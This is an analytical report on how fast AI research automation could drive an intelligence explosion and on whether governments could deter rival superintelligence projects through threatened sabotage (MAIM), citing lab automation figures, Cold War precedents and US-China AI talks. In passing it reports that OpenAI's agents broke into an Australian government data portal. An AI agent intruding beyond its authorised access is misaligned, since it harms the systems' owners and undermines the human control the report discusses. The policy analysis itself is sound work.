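Progress could also be faster than this calculation suggests, because it starts from today's pace and full automation might produce an immediate jump. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million AI researchers if expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's, though OpenAI would have to take those chips away from its customers. Davidson and Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, model this initial jump separately, along with the distance to the limits of software.

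Without such a jump, an explosion would look unremarkable for most of its first year. After nine months, software would have doubled about 2.4 times, compared with twice at today's pace. The company might be able to tell from careful internal measurements that the pace had risen by about 70 percent, but public test scores are probably too noisy to show the increase. A government that waited for obviously faster progress could lose half of its 17 months.

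### Would computing power be the bottleneck?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. They gathered 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers can probably substitute for each other.

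The elasticity of substitution measures how easily researchers can substitute for computing power. If it is above 1, a large increase in AI researchers could keep progress going on a fixed stock of chips. If it is below 1, a shortage of experiments would hold the researchers back, and an explosion driven by software alone would be implausible. Whitfill and Wu estimated 2.58 when they counted computing power directly. But experiments may have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve, so they also counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its biggest models, and got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

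Neither number deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. They warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

The underlying disagreement is about how better algorithms affect experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that algorithmic improvements have made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. Whitfill and Wu note that the same improvements also make the biggest models better, so an experiment at the new frontier takes as much compute as ever. A company could avoid this if small experiments reliably predicted what works at large scale. If experiments a thousandth of the size were good enough, it could run a thousand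 with the compute needed for one. But that gain would happen only once, and to keep removing the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small tests. Chan and colleagues think nobody has the data to settle this.

Training a big model also takes time, often three months or more. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), argues that economists' models leave out the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes, and that truly runaway growth is harder to achieve than those models suggest. In the 17-month calculation, the third doubling already takes less than three months. If each doubling needed a new model that took three months to train, nine doublings would take about 29 months. Companies may be able to avoid some of this wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained.

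People may be the slowest part of AI research. If AI did 90 percent of a research project instantly and humans did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go only ten times as fast, however many copies of the AI were running. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates progress in efficiency, which lets a company run more AI researchers, from progress in capability, which shrinks the set of tasks that only humans can do and which an explosion needs enough of. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

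### What the laboratories report

Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" while people supervise at a high level. The figure rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, and no outsider can check them against the underlying work. Even if the index is accurate, this much automation could have only a modest direct effect on the speed of research. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with much of the rest, so the real gain may be larger. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was a doubling of speed, with 1.3 times at the bottom of its range.

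OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. GovAI's summary of the Chan paper says OpenAI's systems "routinely" complete such tasks. That seems overstated, because in OpenAI's October figures, agents succeeded at only 35 percent of tasks that take four to eight hours. Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of the successes on tasks of that length had needed human intervention. If that was still true in October, agents completed fewer than 18 percent of these tasks unaided.

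Both companies measure work that they chose and organised around their own systems. Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to independent research in their July study, and the original researchers rejected both of the AI's results. The agents ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but a repeat of one problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result, so the failure wasn't limited to one company's model. Both models are older than those the companies now use. Chan and colleagues cite a more favourable case, in which an automated system produced a paper that passed peer review, though at a workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference.

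In September, Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as flat in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* The October figures fit that interpretation less well, because the success rate on the longer tasks had nearly tripled since March. But his question is still a good one, because Epoch's index of the best public models had shown no sign of acceleration by September, even though automation inside the companies was rising fast. AI's extra work may only have been offsetting the growing difficulty of research, as it would if *r* were low or experiments were the bottleneck. Or the gains may not yet have reached public models.

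### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI could keep accelerating AI progress with no growth in staff or chips. This could begin before AI has automated all of the research, and full automation wouldn't guarantee it. The condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research gained from capability} \times \text{capability gained from efficiency} > 1$$

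The return to research is set at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. The last quantity is set at 6.5, with capability measured on Epoch's index. The middle quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher on the index has to make a company's research at least 15 percent more productive.

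Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no proven benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic staff surveyed this spring thought Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

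But the average could hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 points, the gain would be about 19 percent a point, above the threshold. If the true gain was twofold, that figure would fall back to 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. Chan and colleagues cite the same analysis and agree that AI hasn't crossed the threshold but is probably approaching it.

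This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the field is small. Eth and Davidson are among Chan's co-authors, and Whitfill and Wu are among Cunningham's. The same few data sets appear in most of the papers.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe how progress might accelerate and then stall. If training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half, and further improvements to that process barely reduce it. To outsiders, the start of such a spurt could look like the start of an intelligence explosion. An acceleration might also stay narrow, with AI getting rapidly better at tasks that a computer can check, such as making training more efficient, but not at the broader skills that would change an economy or a war. A government that treated early acceleration as proof that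 superintelligence was coming might attack a project that was about to slow down.

### Slow, moderate and fast takeoffs

The warning governments would get from full automation depends on how much more software must improve to reach superintelligence, which nobody knows. The table shows two hypothetical cases, one requiring nine doublings of software efficiency and the other eighteen. Both assume that the number of chips stays fixed and that the doubling time starts at today's 4.5 months.

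| Takeoff after full automation | Nine doublings | Eighteen doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, with a jump: the pace triples at once, then each doubling takes 24 percent less time | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fast: each doubling takes 24 percent less time | 17 months | 19 months |
| Moderate: every doubling takes 4.5 months | 3 years 5 months | 6 years 9 months |
| Slow: each doubling takes 26 percent longer | 10 years | 91 years |

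In the slow case, *r* is 0.75 (with *λ* at 1), which is inside two of the three intervals that Chan and colleagues report. The evidence for *r* is therefore consistent with anything from months to decades. In practice companies would keep buying chips, so 91 years is much too long.

In a fast takeoff, doubling the distance between human researchers and superintelligence adds at most a couple of months. If sceptics are right that this distance is much greater than enthusiasts think, but wrong about *r*, governments would gain very little time. These models exaggerate the effect because they imply infinite progress in finite time, when training times or slow experiments would limit the pace at some point. Still, the most important disagreement for warning time is over whether the loop accelerates at all.

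Even a policy that takes two years to build would be too late in either fast case. In a moderate takeoff, the two-year policy would be ready in time, but one that takes six years would be ready only if superintelligence was eighteen doublings away, and then with nine months to spare. A slow takeoff would leave time for both, but some people who used to expect one have become less confident. Paul Christiano long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually, but in September he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

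Governments can get more warning by acting on earlier signs. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028. If that meant full automation, a fast takeoff without a jump would complete its nine doublings in late 2029. A government that acted on this autumn's reports from the laboratories would then have about three years, twice as long as if it waited for full automation. But the earlier signal is less reliable, because the same reports would have appeared even if AI research were about to stall.

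### Would anyone outside see it?

Because companies use new models internally first, AI could automate much of the research without the public noticing. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either don't properly cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must measure. The companies that publish figures choose their own definitions, so Anthropic's index is hard to compare with OpenAI's success rates. METR's report on Anthropic doesn't supply the missing information, because the company redacted so much.

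Cunningham and colleagues list what they would need to know, mainly how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how research budgets divide between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on how much companies spend running AI for their own research. One clue is OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Outsiders know this only because OpenAI mentioned it when it launched a product.

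The US government could require American companies to report such figures. Chan and colleagues suggest standard indicators, outside auditors and perhaps supervisors inside the companies, like the inspectors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. They also want countries to consider clarifying whether and how they would deter others from scaling up automated research. They acknowledge in a note that it is hard to define precisely when an intelligence explosion has begun. Inspectors from two countries might disagree about whether one had begun at a company, even with full access to its records.

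Neither Washington nor Beijing can require reports from the other country's companies, so each would have to rely on intelligence or on what the other chose to disclose. Satellites would help least in a fast takeoff. If software progress alone is enough for an intelligence explosion, a company can start one in its existing data centres by moving chips from serving customers to research, and the buildings and their power supply would look the same as before. If experiments are the bottleneck, the company will need many more chips, which are slow to install and much easier to spot.

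## How long deterrence takes to build and what governments have in place

In a fast takeoff, governments would have about 17 months to build deterrence if they started when AI research became fully automated, or about three years if they acted on this autumn's reports from the laboratories. Some parts of a deterrence policy take less time than that, but others take more than a decade.

### Lead times in the Cold War

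The United States and the Soviet Union built their system of deterrence from nothing. The first row of the table shows how long the United States had before the Soviet Union caught up, and the other rows show how long it took to get something working.

| What | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear monopoly | First US test, July 1945 | First Soviet test, August 1949 | 4 years |
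| Official doctrine of "massive retaliation" | First US test, July 1945 | President approves it, October 1953 | 8 years |
| Aircraft that detect foreign nuclear tests | Order to the Army Air Forces, September 1947 | Debris from the Soviet test, September 1949 | 2 years |
| Corona spy satellites | President approves them, February 1958 | First film returns from orbit, August 1960 | 2.5 years |
| Polaris missile submarines | Navy sets up a project office, November 1955 | First patrol, November 1960 | 5 years |
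| Moscow-Washington hotline | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Agreement, June 1963; in service, August 1963 | 8 months; 10 months |
| First strategic arms agreements | Talks open, November 1969 | Signature, May 1972 | 2.5 years |

The Washington-Moscow hotline was quick to set up because it needed only teleprinter links and because the Cuban missile crisis had just frightened both governments. During the crisis, some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken many hours to arrive.

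The arms talks lasted thirty months, but the agreements took over five years from first proposal to signature. Lyndon Johnson proposed the talks in January 1967, and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed their opening by more than a year. The agreements also relied on satellites already in orbit for other reasons to check compliance.

Two years was fast for a detection system, but the aircraft could only find debris from a bomb that had already exploded, so Washington learned of the Soviet bomb too late to prevent it. A government that wants to stop a rival from building superintelligence has to detect the project before it is finished, which is harder.

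### Doctrine came after the bomb

Hendrycks and colleagues say that deterrence policy has to come before the capability. Nuclear deterrence policy came after the weapons, although a few people had started thinking about the problem earlier. In June 1945, a month before the first test, a committee of Manhattan Project scientists led by James Franck warned that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would set off an arms race. In 1946 the strategist Bernard Brodie argued that the main purpose of American forces would now be to avert wars rather than win them.

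The US government moved more slowly. In a September 1948 paper, the National Security Council told the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons, but left open when the president would order it. Massive retaliation, the threat to answer Soviet aggression with nuclear strikes, became official policy only in 1953. Missile submarines that could survive a surprise attack began patrols in 1960.

The superpowers improvised for fifteen years without a nuclear war, which could support the case for waiting, though they may have been lucky. They also had time, because the first bombs were scarce and not decisive. A Pentagon study of May 1949 concluded that the atomic offensive in American war plans would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive weapon within months, governments would not have that time to improvise.

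American doctrine also aimed to deter Soviet attacks rather than Soviet bomb-building. In 1946 Washington offered to put atomic energy under an international authority, and Moscow rejected the plan. Washington never announced that it would attack a Soviet bomb project, and it didn't carry out the strikes on China's programme that officials discussed in the 1960s. The early nuclear age therefore offers no clear example of one great power deterring another from building the weapon. MAIM aims to deter development, so it has to be in place before the capability exists, but these precedents don't settle whether it can work.

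The record is more encouraging for strategies that aim to deter use, such as Frelinger and Mueller's. It suggests that a government can settle its doctrine late if the forces behind it are hard to destroy. On that reading, a government should start with the hardware that takes long to build and word its threats later.

### What would be slow today

Military hardware now takes longer to build. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2025 that major US weapons programmes were taking almost 12 years on average to deliver even an initial capability. That is more than twice as long as Polaris took, though Polaris had top priority and plenty of money. This delay matters less for MAIM, which would rely mainly on cyberattacks that don't require large hardware to be built, and missiles that could hit a data centre already exist. It is a bigger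 problem for the defences that Frelinger and Mueller want against AI-enabled forces, because an adversary could change its software many times in 12 years.

Protecting AI from theft is also slow. In a 2024 report on securing model weights, RAND researchers defined five levels of security, the highest of which would stop most operations by the most capable states. They judged that no AI company could yet reach that level, and that doing so would take years and require help from national security agencies. Congress has since told the National Security Agency to write guidance for protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to Lawfare's review of the defence authorisation act for 2026. If companies follow the guidance, American projects will become harder to sabotage, which helps Rideout and works against MAIM.

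Governments can build the capacity to test AI sooner. Britain announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, turned it into an institute that November and published its first test results in May 2024, 13 months after the announcement. But the institute tests models that companies choose to hand over, which is much easier than assessing one that a rival is hiding.

The Pentagon has longer to assess the AI it already uses. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that the Pentagon's standard method for assessing models isn't due until June 2027 and the assessments aren't due until January 2028, two years after Congress ordered them. The requirement leaves out systems with fewer than 500 users a year and those still in research, which may include the most powerful ones.

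The next table applies these lead times to work that begins in January 2027. The dates are rough extrapolations from single cases.

| Component | Basis | Lead time | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel for reporting incidents | 1963 hotline | 10 months | Late 2027 |
| Body that tests domestic AI | British institute | 13 months | Early 2028 |
| New system for detecting foreign projects | Test-detection aircraft, Corona | 2 to 2.5 years | 2029 |
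| Negotiated limits | 1972 arms agreements | 2.5 to 5.5 years | Mid-2029 to mid-2032 |
| Major new weapon | Polaris, current US programmes | 5 to 12 years | 2032 to late 2038 |

A government can work on several components at once, so the lead time of the whole policy is that of its slowest part, unless one part has to wait for another. Suppose that drafting a red line takes six months, preparing a response takes a year and building a detection system takes two and a half. If talks about inspections can't begin until the detection technology exists, and then take another two and a half years, the total is

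$$L = \max(0.5,\ 1,\ 2.5) + 2.5 = 5 \text{ years}$$

Starting the talks at once would halve that, provided that the other side agreed to discuss technology that didn't work yet.

If full automation of AI research comes in mid-2028 and a fast takeoff ends in late 2029, a channel and a testing body would be ready before the takeoff began. A new detection system might be ready before it ended, but MAIM needs one at the start, while there is still something to sabotage. A state that wanted to practise MAIM would therefore have to rely on the spies, satellites and cyber units it already has. It could easily add a red line and the rehearsals Stokes recommends, but the policy's effectiveness would still depend on how much the state already knows about its rival's laboratories.

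### What Washington has

No state has published a deterrence policy for superintelligence or said publicly which AI projects it would not tolerate or how it would respond to them. A government might have drafted a policy in secret and might even have warned a rival privately. A private warning can deter the rival that receives it, but other states would not learn from it which projects would provoke a response.

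The closest thing in American law is the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the defence authorisation act for 2026. It required the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026, co-chaired by the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must analyse how AI might reach AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it and develop options to defend against their use of it. It must also work out how the Pentagon should adopt such systems and keep people in command of them.

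The mandate is closer to Rideout than to MAIM because it covers defending against an adversary's use of AGI and includes nothing about stopping anyone from building it. It also doesn't define AGI.

The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. If the report is on time, it will come eighteen months after Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill for a similar committee on 31 July 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025), a gap about as long as the fast takeoff.

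The committee's report may be thin. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed or had met, though the Pentagon doesn't have to announce either. The law gives the committee no staff or budget of its own and requires only one meeting a quarter, so it might meet three or four times before reporting. Its members are busy and could easily delegate the work to subordinates with less authority. In March Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon for a briefing on its plans, and Basumallik and colleagues hope such attention from Congress will keep the committee going until it expires at the end of 2027. As of July, the drafts of the 2027 defence bill also had provisions on adversaries' AI capabilities, autonomous weapons and AI procurement.

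Elsewhere the administration has been more interested in speed. In a January strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". On 5 June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their procurement rules so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. Neither document would deter a rival from building superintelligence, although faster adoption might strengthen American defences.

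Under the voluntary White House accord of September, the companies agreed to internal controls, external audits and regular discussions of safety standards, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. The audits could eventually give Washington a better view of its own industry, but a company can withdraw from them when they matter most.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. If its 120-day deadline runs from that date, its report is due on 1 February 2027, one day after the Pentagon committee's. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is a vice chair of the force, and his office also has a seat on the committee.

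The force will look at risks to banks, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services, and at biological threats, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Its charter also reportedly raises the possibility of legally requiring AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Such a requirement would be useful whenever superintelligence arrives. None of the reported topics is about deterring another state. In an interview quoted in STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high", which suggests his own view is closer to racing.

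The force's name is misleading. Five days before announcing it, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", except in statutory documents. An American official who talks about SI may therefore mean ordinary AI, such as a chatbot. The US government would need a different term if it ever declared a red line on superintelligence.

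Washington practises something close to denial by restricting chip exports. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the Commerce Department tightened the rules again on 16 November to cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was probably many years behind in chips. Such restrictions make a Chinese bid for superintelligence less likely to succeed, but they give Beijing little reason to hold back, because they apply whether or not it does.

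Some of the pressure on the administration is to ban superintelligence. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people might lose control of superintelligence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari shared the essay and called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, saying this couldn't wait until 2027.

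### Allied governments

America's allies have built institutions to test and regulate AI. Britain's AI Security Institute can assess a model's capabilities, but it cannot stop a foreign project or inspect one that is kept secret.

The European Union has gone further by writing a threshold into law. Under its AI Act, a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has to notify the European Commission, and the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The threshold is a little like a red line because it is measurable and crossing it has consequences, though these are extra duties and possible fines. The act applies to models that companies offer in Europe and exempts AI built solely for military or national security purposes, so a government building superintelligence in secret could ignore it.

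### Beijing and the talks with Washington

China's public position favours cooperation on AI risks and opposes attempts to hold its industry back. At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes both exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. These positions would make it awkward for Beijing to threaten sabotage openly, though a covert service might not feel bound by them.

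The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they discussed it again in New York, in the first AI dialogue under their mechanism for trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it, according to a Chinese state television report carried by Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two sides agreed to make the dialogue permanent and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue".

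According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expects the US and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and that he wants their dialogue to prevent misunderstandings. Both would help a deterrence policy, because a state that can't tell an accident from an attack may retaliate for an accident. OpenAI's agents have already broken into an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar intrusion wasn't deliberate.

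The channel still needs rules. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who will answer at each end. Neither government seems to have answered his questions publicly in the roughly ten weeks since the September announcement, which is about as long as the 1963 hotline took to go from agreement to service. Even a working line may go unused in a crisis. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but the Pentagon said Beijing declined its request for a call when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

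According to Bessent, Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He told CNBC that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes beyond the November 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA points out that it doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, and neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would check, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has been using AI to make decisions faster than its opponents can, so a strict reading would take away some of that advantage. The Shenzhen understanding covers only how armies use AI, so both countries remain free to build whatever they like.

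The next round of the dialogue was due in November, on the 27th according to the Taiwanese newspaper report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN), but neither side appears to have published a result by early December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution doesn't expect the talks to lead to an arms control treaty, which he calls "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If he is right, the two governments have not yet started negotiating limits.

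Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their governments' AI dialogue began within the trade talks, and trade relations are tense. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 and that Washington announced plans in late November for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. A tariff dispute could stall the AI dialogue, just as the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the US-Soviet arms talks planned for 1968 by more than a year, although the invasion had nothing to do with missiles.

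## Whether a threat of sabotage can work before the capability exists

Even a government with good spies, satellites and cyber units might be unable to practise MAIM. Critics doubt that it could see what a rival was building, say in advance what it would attack, or convince the rival that it was serious. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), by two colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, replied to the main criticisms that September.

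### Seeing what a rival is doing

Under MAIM, governments would mainly watch one another's chips, computing power and data centres. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this isn't enough, because progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American competitors. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, although DeepSeek was not running a secret military project.

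Arnold expects spying to be easier for China than for the United States, since security at American laboratories is lax and Chinese companies have close ties to a state with few limits on counterintelligence. Spying also creates suspicion, because the access that lets a state monitor a rival's progress may let it steal the results.

He describes two mistakes American agencies could make. They might fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory had adopted a powerful new model design, and China would reach superintelligence first. Or they might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and sabotage it. China might then retaliate.

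It is hard to reduce one error without increasing the other. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in any year that the rival is making a real bid (this figure, like the others here, is invented).

| Basis for attacking | Chance of attack if the rival makes a bid | Chance of attack if it doesn't | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak signs from spies and satellites | 80% | 10% | 30% |
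| Strong signs from spies and satellites | 40% | 1% | 68% |
| Inspections as well | 95% | 1% | 83% |

Over 1,000 such years there would be 50 bids and 950 years without one. A government that acted on weak signs would catch 40 of the bids and raise 95 false alarms, so only 40 of its 135 alarms would be real. If it waited for strong signs, its alarms would be more trustworthy, but it would miss 30 of the 50 bids.

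False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a rival compares its risk of being attacked if it makes a bid with its risk if it holds back. If the government acts on weak signs, making a bid raises the rival's risk by 70 percentage points. If the government acts only on strong signs, the increase is 39 points. The more careful government therefore launches fewer unjustified attacks but is easier to defy. With inspections, the increase is 94 points, which is why so much of the MAIM proposal depends on them.

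Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that states won't rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage would provide one. The first point is fair, and the second may be right. But no government has yet agreed to such inspections, and Arnold objects to relying on AI-assisted verification tools that don't exist. Until those tools exist, only the first two rows are available.

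Arnold also worries that a takeoff could be over before anyone reacts. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months to years between automated research and superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time. They seem too confident about the shorter projections, since even a 17-month takeoff might look unremarkable to outsiders for most of its first year.

### Choosing a red line

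David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a government which draws its red line at fully automated AI research will react about as late as possible. A fleet of AIs that writes ordinary software is legitimate, and its owner might quickly switch it to AI research.

A rival could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Suppose AI led 26 percent of a Chinese company's research, Anthropic's figure for Claude in August. If the share rose by 5 points a month, it would reach 100 percent in about 15 months, and no month would look much worse than the one before. Washington would also have to estimate the share without the company's help.

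An earlier line based on capabilities would catch ordinary commercial models, because AI that gets better at programming usually gets better at AI research too. Developers also can't reliably predict how capable a new model will be, and they often improve it considerably after training.

Abecassis finds the original proposal circular because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening things that have no clear connection with dangerous AI. He compares this to blackmail and says it appears to be unprecedented.

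Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive, and no one has taken down the US power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody has defined exactly when NATO would shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew NATO never would. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to start with a vague line and clarify it through regular talks or, if talks fail, through small acts of sabotage.

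Vague threats are better at deterring attacks on power grids than at deterring the automation of AI research. A blackout is unmistakable, and no company needs to cause one to do its work. But AI companies automate their research every day, so they can't know from a vague threat which automation to avoid.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power that frontier AI requires. Governments could see these more easily and would have more time to respond. But this line would restrict what American and Chinese companies already do, which makes it closer to the ban that others at his institute favour than to MAIM. Arnold's objection also applies, since a company with better algorithms might stay below the limit.

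### Striking first and striking back

MAIM threatens to destroy a project, whereas mutual assured destruction, which it is named after, threatens retaliation. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list the conditions behind nuclear deterrence: a nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim knows who launched it, and enough of the victim's weapons survive to devastate the attacker.

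A government that carries out a MAIM threat has to act on a forecast, before anyone has attacked it. Its rival may deny everything and still has its whole nuclear arsenal.

A state with missile submarines has time to check whether a warning is real, because it will still be able to retaliate tomorrow, but a state that relies on sabotage may lose its only chance by waiting. Mazarr therefore says that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on neither side being able to gain from a first strike.

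Hendrycks and Khoja call most comparisons with nuclear deterrence unhelpful. They say MAIM is a form of pre-emption, so it does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who was responsible. A company that expects someone to sabotage its training run has less reason to start one, whoever the saboteur is. This is a good answer to critics whose only objection is that MAIM differs from the nuclear model, but it does not address how the victim might respond.

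Wildeford and Delaney point out that sabotage can itself be deterred. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. This complicates the argument of Hendrycks and Khoja, whose main example of successful ambiguity is the threat that protects the American grid. If that threat deters China from attacking power stations, it might also deter China from attacking the data centres of an American superintelligence project.

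For MAIM to work, Washington has to believe that China would sabotage the project, and China has to doubt that Washington would retaliate severely. That is possible if Chinese leaders are sure that they will otherwise lose their independence for good, but much less likely if they only suspect it. Physical attacks are especially hard to threaten, because American commanders might mistake a conventional Chinese missile for a nuclear one.

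Peacetime attacks on data centres are also far outside current norms. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand what superintelligence could do, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but if the norm changes only once superintelligence is obviously near, it will be too late to discourage anyone from starting to build it.

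### Would sabotage stop the project?

Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI is more vulnerable because it depends on a few enormous data centres and a fragile supply chain. Both could be right, since a saboteur might stop one training run by disabling a single site but would have to disable far more to prevent the rival from starting again elsewhere.

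Developers save copies of a model during training, so they may lose only the work since the last good copy if an attack corrupts a run. In two tabletop exercises about superintelligence that Abecassis saw, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other. This slowed both countries, but espionage, cyberattacks and missile strikes never halted AI development. He admits that this is a limited sample.

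In a 2025 commentary for RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also objected that a state threatened with sabotage might as well continue its project, since it would lose the project whether it gave it up or ignored the threat and was attacked.

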